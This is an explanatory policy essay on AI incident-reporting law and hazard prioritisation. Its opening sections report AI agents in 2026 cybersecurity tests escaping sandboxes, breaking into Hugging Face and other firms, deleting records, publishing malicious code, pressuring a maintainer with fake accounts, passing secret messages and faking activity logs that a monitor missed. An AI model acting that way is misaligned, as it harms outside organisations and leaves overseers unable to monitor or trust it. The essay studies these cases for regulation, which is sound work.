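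The need for flexibility is a much better reason to leave tests vague than to leave the definition of a catastrophic outcome vague. New models quickly make old tests obsolete, but they do not change how many deaths are too many. A company could commit to preventing any incident that kills more than 100 people, state how small the chance of such an incident must be, and still revise its tests every month.

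## Did the AI break-ins of 2026 meet the legal definitions?

Several times in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during evaluations of their hacking skills. The break-ins were an early test of two legal terms that determine what developers must report to governments, "critical safety incident" in American laws and bills and "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act. Whether most of the break-ins met either definition depends on whether that definition requires harm to have already happened.

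### What the models did

The largest case involved OpenAI. In July the company gave hacking exercises to AI agents running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began getting around the sandbox's restrictions on 8 July. They suspected that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, held the answers to the exercises, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

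The agents took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also entered four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI (2026).

Anthropic searched its own test records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

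- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
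- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything. It has since notified everyone affected.

In the UK AI Security Institute's case, also in July, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Meta disclosed a break-in during testing in August, and Google confirmed one in September.

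### California's four clauses

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised (more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage)
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
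- a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three clauses require harm, but their thresholds are oddly uneven. "Bodily injury" has no minimum, so a runaway model that broke one technician's wrist would be reportable. If the same model destroyed $900 million worth of data and hurt nobody, none of the three clauses would apply, because property damage must reach $1 billion. A fall in the victim's share price would not count toward that total, since SB 53, like the FRONTIER Act, excludes lost share value from property damage.

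Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the clauses to the Hugging Face break-in soon after it became public. They ruled out the first three because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited. They doubted that the break-in met every part of the remaining clause, on deception.

The evidence of deception has become stronger since July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were trying to get the test answers, but faking logs undermines a developer's monitoring whatever the goal.

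The exception for tests in California's AI law probably does not apply. It appears only in the deception clause and covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the opposite, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

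The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The break-in followed two of the pathways in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control. But a few stolen files are weak evidence that a similar attack could kill fifty people or cost $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make its mistakes potentially more serious, so this condition could cover almost everything or almost nothing. A lawyer could reasonably argue either side, though the case for reporting is stronger than it looked in July.

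Anthropic's break-ins fit the deception clause less well, because the company found no attempt to conceal evidence. But when Anthropic ran a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 records, the system missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. SB 53 does not specify whether a model can use "deceptive techniques" without intending to deceive. The fake accounts in the British case were clearly deceptive, but they targeted a software maintainer, and the clause covers only deception of the model's developer.

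All four clauses also apply only to models above the law's compute threshold.

### Loss of control without an injury

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, copies California's four clauses but removes the injury condition from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would therefore be reportable.

The bill does not define loss of control, but the Hugging Face case would probably qualify. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and it is hard to call a model controlled when its developer does not know what it is doing. A company could reply that it regained control within a day of noticing. That reply would succeed under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which counts a case as loss of control only if there is no clear path to regaining it.

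Anthropic's cases are less clear. Its models had instructions to hack and reached the internet through a connection that people had left open. In July the company considered the break-ins closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, after further experiments suggested that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Clearer evidence that its targets were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous.

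Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Anthropic would have had to decide in July, when its first interpretation weighed against reporting, and it took weeks to learn that this interpretation was wrong. Any reporting term that depends on why a model did something has this serious weakness.

### Europe's serious incident

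The AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the most relevant of these for Hugging Face. The company lost control of confidential code and had to clean up its systems, but the Act does not specify how much damage is "serious". The smaller Opus 4.7 break-in may be more likely to meet the definition. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the part of the definition that covers fundamental rights has no minimum severity. If the user data the model downloaded belonged to people whom EU law protects, a few hundred records could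 be enough.

The Act may not apply to these tests at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that internal research models and pre-market tests therefore generally fall outside the rules, so incidents in test environments may not be covered.

This argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which drove most of the attack and was never going to be released. It is weaker for models already on the market, such as GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun supplying to selected partners in June. A developer's duties for a released model should not disappear whenever the developer tests it again. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers presumably meant planned trials, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool, and an accidental sandbox leak fits that phrase poorly.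 The exemption is perverse because models are often tested without their usual safeguards, so the exempt period can be the most dangerous one.

### The results compared

The OECD's terms are the easiest to apply, because an AI incident only has to cause some actual harm, and a hazard only has to be something that could plausibly lead to harm. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, labels the case an AI incident because it harmed property. That label seems right, though an AI system generated it and it is not an official OECD view.

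| Case | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | EU serious incident | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | Arguable, as deception | Probably, as loss of control | Arguable, as harm to property | Incident |
| Opus 4.7, user data and deleted records | No | Arguable | Probably, if EU law protects the users | Incident |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | No | Arguable | Arguable | Incident |
| Anthropic's research model, one application | No | Arguable, though it stopped itself | Doubtful | Incident |
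| Mythos 5, British test | No, it deceived an outsider | Arguable | No, without harm | Hazard |

We assume in the EU column that the testing exemption does not apply, and in the two American columns that the models exceed the compute threshold.

### What the regulators received

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). At a legislative hearing on 10 August, its deputy director Jonathan Snow said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before the independent investigation described the faked logs. Mission Local found that Anthropic's and Meta's cases had not triggered the law either. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities. California's attorney general has opened an investigation.

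Outsiders cannot check what incident reports Cal OES has received. The reports are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the agency's first annual summary is not due until 2027. That summary will be anonymized and combine all the incidents, so it may reveal little, given how few companies build frontier models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

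The state would not have learned much from an SB 53 report anyway, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary technical report is far more detailed.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission before going public, officials said in a Reuters story carried by The Financial Express on 31 July. OpenAI later filed a formal incident report about a different case, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed the filing but would not give its date. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

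The filing suggests that OpenAI did not treat the testing exemption as a reason not to report, but it does not settle whether the incident met the legal definition. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company can therefore report a case that it believes falls outside the definition.

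### What the Moran bill would have covered

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader reporting bill on 25 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents left their sandbox. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477, referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Secretary decide which models to cover based on their capabilities or other thresholds, so it could cover a dangerous model even if training it took little computation.

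Developers would have seven days to report a model that tried to evade oversight, deceive its testers or gain unauthorised access to a system, even if the attempt failed or caused no harm. Penalties could reach $2 million a day.

According to OpenAI's chronology, agents had found a way onto the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop the test. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI had recognised the activity behind the alert as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, a report would have been due by 4 July, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

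However, OpenAI might have claimed an exception. The bill excludes behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in real use. The exception probably would not have applied, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of OpenAI's own network. The exception's last condition is poor because a developer can hardly know within seven days how a model would behave in real use.

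The bill handles near misses more cleverly. A near miss is reportable if a serious danger was reasonably likely to materialise and only luck, or someone other than the developer, prevented it. The hospital attack described earlier would meet that test if the developer learned of it, because a technician stopped it by disconnecting the server. If the developer's own filter had stopped the model from writing the attack code, the developer would have nothing to report. This rule limits the number of reports and focuses attention on cases where safeguards failed.

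Other parts of the bill are much looser. A developer must report capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" serious cyberattacks, even if nobody has used them. After Mythos, that probably covers every leading model. Few companies build such models, so the number of reports would be manageable, but they would describe a model's capabilities rather than an incident.

The bill also prevents governments from using a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. This should encourage candour, but officials who learn of negligence from a report must find other evidence before they can act against the company.

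### Missed warnings and false alarms

If a term covers only actual harm, regulators learn about a danger only once it has hurt someone or caused damage. Arnold and Llerena make this objection to the state laws, which are meant to inform governments before a disaster. The events of May and June were useful warnings, but the clauses in SB 53 that depend on injury or damage could not have covered them.

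Reporting those warnings might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff saw several of them and misjudged their importance, and an official reading a short summary could easily have done the same. But having to explain to a regulator why a test should continue might at least have brought the matter to senior managers, who OpenAI says did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

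The opposite danger is too many reports. In its September review, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. An automated scan selected 9.2 million for closer inspection, and these contained only the four known incidents, which involved seven test runs. The EU unit that enforces the rules had 36 people in August, according to The Next Web. If a law had required Anthropic to report each of the 9.2 million records, the unit would have received about 256,000 reports per person.

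No legislator would write such a rule, but a vague phrase such as "potentially unsafe behaviour" could lead cautious companies to act as if one existed. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes one compromise, in which companies would have to report deaths and other grave events but could choose whether to report near misses. The 2026 cases are evidence against relying on voluntary reporting. OpenAI disclosed its case only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that volunteer information also attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

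A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, even if no one suffers a loss. It would have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and all four of Anthropic's incidents. Nobody would have to determine within days whether a model meant to deceive or how close it came to a catastrophe. The rule would produce few reports, since Anthropic's very large search found only seven such runs.

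This rule would not cover the British case if the model only submitted code and never broke in. It would also not cover warnings inside a developer's own network. Developers could include those warnings in the summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 already requires, normally every three months. California would first have to set minimum contents, because the law covers only assessments that a company chooses to make.

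A reporting deadline also has little effect if nobody looks for incidents. Under SB 53, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in January, and the company found it in August while gathering records for an outside review. A company that never searches its records could take even longer without missing the deadline, so reporting rules also need to require companies to monitor for incidents.

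## Which AI hazards should come first, and who disagrees?

No government can prepare equally for every AI hazard, so officials have to rank them, and the order depends partly on what they decide to count. In an example with invented figures, a country of 10 million people faces three hazards.

- Hazard A is a cyberattack on a chemical plant, with a 10% chance each year of killing 60 people.
- Hazard B is an engineered virus, with a 0.01% chance each year of killing 2 million.
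- Hazard C is faulty medical software, which kills 300 people a year, one at a time.

| Measure | A | B | C | Top hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 6 | 200 | 300 | C |
| Chance of one incident with more than 50 casualties | 10% | 0.01% | 0 | A |
| Chance of one incident with more than 1 million deaths | 0 | 0.01% | 0 | B |

People who agree on the facts can still put different hazards first. A health ministry would probably start with the medical software. An official applying the threshold in American state laws would start with the chemical plant, and a planner worried about the country's survival would start with the virus.

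A small error in an estimated probability could reverse the ranking by expected deaths. If the virus had a 0.02% chance instead of 0.01%, it would rank above the software.

### What 272 experts feared most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on a much longer list of risks. The list had 24 categories, which an earlier project had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 frameworks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

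Experts estimated severity only for the categories they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that could occur over the next five years, so 15 points on "catastrophic" meant a 15% chance. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

They did this for two futures. Under "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make sensible, cost-effective efforts. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With better mitigation, five stayed above 10%:

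- dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or design weapons, which fell from 21.5% to 12%
- weapons and cyberattacks, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, which fell from 21% to 12%
- the centralisation of power among those who own powerful AI, which fell from 18% to 11%
- environmental harm, at 12% with mitigation
- inequality and unemployment, at 11% with mitigation

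The chance remained at least 5% for all 24 categories. Among the leading categories, the danger from developers racing one another fell the most, from about 17% to 7%. Misalignment fell by 8 points to 9%.

These figures should not be combined into one because the risks can overlap. For example, a virus designed with a model's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) includes the researchers' warning against any such total.

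### Why the percentages are so high

This study counts a $100 billion financial loss as a catastrophe, as well as 1 million deaths, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. Treating the two as equivalent implies a value of only $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

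The losses can also accumulate across many incidents. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that every year. One participant doubted that mitigation could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. Hazard C could therefore count as catastrophic in this study if it cost enough, but it could not under SB 53's single-incident rule.

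The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Worried experts may also have been keener to take part, and 79% of the Delphi panel came from Europe or North America. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimated a less than 0.5% chance that AI would kill roughly a billion people by 2030. That estimate is compatible with the panel's, because a billion deaths is a thousand times the panel's threshold.

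The order of the top hazards is also uncertain. The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for centralised power (12.1% to 24.8%), so either could be the greater danger. Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with just 26.8%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but twentieth for severity.

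The study's last round ended before the 2026 break-ins and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, so a new panel might worry more about cyberattacks. The study is a better guide to which hazards specialists fear than to how likely each one is. Its list is broader than most security agencies would choose, since few of them would include unemployment alongside weapons.

### Harms that are already happening

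Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, wants governments to deal first with harms AI already causes. Texas Public Radio's guide *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists biased hiring tools, mass surveillance and exploited workers among the concerns of people who share her view. Officials can count these harms and check whether a remedy works, but nobody can do that for human extinction.

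Gebru also distrusts the companies that warn of extinction. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing their products as superintelligent instead of discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they are lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

A participant in the Delphi study gave an example of such a harm causing deaths without attracting attention. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, which reduces their chances of a transplant. The participant suggested that this causes dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. The formulas are ordinary statistics, but an AI system that made the same mistake would be a real example of Hazard C.

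Security testing would not find a flaw like that. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who also took part in the study, told TechTarget that a model can resist every hacker and still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

The dispute is partly about money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes how the prospect of extinction makes every other problem look small, and points to the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Experiments can test whether such warnings also distract the public from present harms.

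Gebru's charge about motives doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, because a company can profit from a correct warning. Some of the people who give the warnings have also left the companies. A better reply is that fixing today's harms may do nothing about a rarer one. An audit that made hiring software fair, for example, would not make Hazard B less likely. Past deaths are also a poor guide to rare disasters, since a government that ranked hazards by the previous year's deaths would have put pandemics near the bottom of its list in 2019.

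### Attackers with better tools

Others would start with people who use AI to kill on a large scale. Drexel and Withers's case for concentrating on catastrophes close to existing security threats mostly supports this priority. The scientist Michael Nielsen reaches a similar priority out of concern about a greater danger, artificial superintelligence. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is its raw power, which makes dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than whether a rogue system escapes.

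Nielsen thinks this point has two neglected consequences. The first is that people who find rogue machines implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole danger. The second concerns alignment, which aims to make models pursue the goals people give them. Much of this work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and a perfectly obedient model would be useful to the makers of Hazard B's virus.

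The evidence on AI-designed viruses is mixed. *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, in The Free Press Journal, summarises an article by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. Walsh cites a Stanford University experiment in which scientists used a genetic AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory synthesised for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. But he also notes that a virus that kills its hosts too quickly has less chance to spread, so the most infectious viruses tend to be less deadly.

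That biological limit is a good argument against extinction but a weak one against catastrophe. Walsh points out that COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity, but that was still far more than a million people. Engineered viruses could therefore get lower priority only if the danger is defined as extinction rather than by the Delphi threshold.

The main weakness of putting misuse first is that it assumes a human with a harmful plan. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to attack it. A government that relied only on defences against bad users, such as identity checks and filters for suspicious customers, would have missed this incident because no such user was involved.

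### Loss of control and extinction

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, are among those most worried about losing control of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

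Those who put extinction risks first argue that extinction is permanent. A country that loses 2 million people to a virus can rebuild and prepare better for the next one, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so all the preparation has to happen beforehand.

Which hazards should come first depends partly on how capable AI will become. Alexander argues in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. This is a sound argument against an all-knowing machine, but a system would not have to know everything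 to escape its developers' control.

The break-ins are this camp's best evidence so far. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack and left tens of thousands of messages about it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that future agents would hide their activity better, so there might never be a clearer warning.

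Critics mostly attack the arithmetic. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of extinction means 800 expected deaths a year, more than any of the three invented hazards, though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction.

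The article recommends the atomic bomb project as an example. In 1942 scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. The first test went ahead in 1945.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can yet calculate the risk of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. But extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so any estimate rests on personal judgement.

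Published estimates of the probability of AI doom vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers cited by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more.

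The lack of past cases makes any estimate of the odds of extinction unreliable, including a low one such as one in a million. Researchers can study how agents escape from tests without agreeing on those odds. The events of 2026 justify funding that work, but not ranking every other hazard lower on the basis of a guessed probability.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control, with effects that will depend on how institutions adopt it. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not mean trivial. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that AI will take decades to transform the economy because there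 are so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and economic change.

If *AI as Normal Technology* is right, societies have time to adapt, and the best protection against catastrophe is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock from any source. The version of the essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter argues that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

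*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, from AI as Normal Technology, takes large disasters seriously and treats AI as an amplifier of dangers that governments have long neglected. A panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in 2019 that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1–2 per person per year. Governments have ignored most of the recommendations that at least 11 such panels have made since 2009. Cybersecurity may be in a worse state. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb.

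Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this warning deserves study. They consider warnings of extinction mistaken but sincere, whereas Gebru suspects self-interest.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo's forecast *AI 2027*, disputes nearly all of this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that controlling AI systems will be enough without aligning them. It also objects to setting aside a whole category of dangers as "speculative".

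Slow adoption protects less than it seems to, because attackers can use AI against victims who have not adopted it. A hospital might take five years to approve an AI system for its wards, but criminals can use a new model on the day they get it. Hugging Face had not installed the agents that broke into it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and the same reasoning applies there. Slow adoption limits mass unemployment far better than it limits Hazard A or Hazard B.

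### Pathways before probabilities

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal want analysts to examine how an AI disaster would happen before estimating its odds. They don't claim expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers disputing predictions of environmental apocalypse. In their experience, new dangers usually resemble old ones, and the useful remedies are more readily available than either side admits.

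Their best example is a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could cause extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions might die. It considered extinction plausible if an AI system secretly produced huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. RAND's critics ask why a system that could secretly take over industry on that scale could not also make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

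Breaking a hazard into steps can improve a ranking. Suppose Hazard B's 0.01% combines a 10% chance that a group tries to make the virus, a 1% chance that it succeeds and a 10% chance that the virus then escapes containment by health authorities:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

A better AI model might change only the middle step. If it doubled the chance of success to 2%, the risk would double, but officials could cancel the increase by halving the chance that the virus spreads. Chin models six catastrophic risks as steps of this kind, from hazard to harm. The Delphi study did not, and Saeri and colleagues concede that its experts may have imagined different pathways to the same threshold.

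Analysts can examine only the pathways they have thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that many catastrophic risks from advanced AI are both unobserved and unanticipated, partly because people infer future dangers from past ones. They propose generating and refining disaster scenarios systematically. If Hazard B had five other routes, each as likely as the known one, its expected deaths would rise to about 1,200 a year, well above Hazard C's.

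The Breakthrough writers also dismiss the break-ins too quickly. They stress that the models were being tested with safeguards switched off, and compare this to test pilots pushing an aircraft to its limits. The comparison is partly fair, but a test pilot doesn't damage other people's property without knowing it.

### Facts, values and definitions

People often disagree about priorities for different reasons. Two officials could accept every figure for the three invented hazards and still choose differently, because one counts each death equally and the other gives extra weight to a loss that could destroy the country. More research would not resolve that disagreement, though evidence might help if they disagreed about whether the virus had a 0.01% or a 0.02% chance. If they disagreed only about which hazards to call "catastrophic", they could settle the matter by each stating a number of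 deaths.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models escape control in ordinary use or only in tests? | Fact | Monitoring and incident reports |
| How much does a model help an untrained person make a pathogen? | Fact | Controlled trials |
| How quickly will the effects of AI spread? | Fact | Data on adoption, over several years |
| Should a permanent loss outweigh a larger number of ordinary deaths? | Value | Political decision |
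| May a government restrict people because of a danger it cannot estimate? | Value | Political decision |
| Does "doom" include a collapse that leaves survivors? | Definition | Naming the outcome |

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Axios notes that some people use "doom" for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the death of all humans within a decade, and Amodei's range of 10–25% was for a "catastrophic outcome". Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a newsletter essay on international relations, describes such figures as bids in an auction. Because the figures refer to different outcomes, the higher number doesn't necessarily come from the more worried person.

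Breakthrough makes a similar complaint about the term "misalignment", which covers both a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and one that disobeys an order not to hack. Separate words for the two failures would help, because preventing the first requires a model to refuse an order and preventing the second requires it to obey one.

Disputes about facts and values overlap most over responsibility. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement over who is vulnerable is largely about facts, while disagreement over who is responsible is largely about values. Two participants could agree on how many people AI had harmed and still disagree about who was responsible. One compared AI to a knife and held users responsible for its misuse. Another compared developers to social media platforms, which the participant thought should answer for the falsehoods that individuals share.

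Some people would put a different danger first. Texas Public Radio reports that David Sacks, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others on the "tech right" worry more that regulation will let China overtake the United States. Their view combines a forecast about the effects of regulation with a judgement about whose advantage matters. According to Hegemon, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that treating existential threats as matters of national security can make them worse, because each state's survival increasingly depends on what the others do.

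### What the money would buy

Spending on a high-ranking hazard can be a poor use of money if little can be done about it. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was, not which safeguards work or what they cost. Suppose that in the invented country, $3 million a year would correct half of the errors in the medical software, saving 150 lives a year at $20,000 each. Preparing properly for pandemics would cost the country $10–20 million a year at the rate the 2019 panel estimated. If that halved the chance of Hazard B, it would save an expected 100 lives a year at $100,000–200,000 each.

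The software comes first on that calculation, but the calculation understates the case for pandemic preparation because it leaves out the lives that preparation would save in natural outbreaks. Preparation would also work in much the same way whether terrorists or an AI system had released the virus, so people who disagree about which of those to fear could still support the same budget.

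## Do the words used change what governments do?

A definition in a statute determines which companies must report, when officials may act and which other laws the statute overrides. These legal effects are fairly easy to trace through the text of bills. A word can also persuade people by making a danger sound more urgent or a technology more impressive, but this effect is harder to find, even where researchers have looked for it.

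### Which state laws would survive

The legal effect is clearest in preemption, where federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. That wording covered almost any AI law a state might pass, and the Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

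The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, was narrower. It would have blocked only state laws "specifically" regulating the development of AI models, and only for three years. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also have exempted laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, such as negligence suits.

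The clause applied to all development rules, not only those on catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office expected it to displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a law on watermarks. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish that from preemption. Calling the laws "federalized" rather than "preempted" suggests that Washington is taking over their protections, not that the states are losing them, but the legal result is the same.

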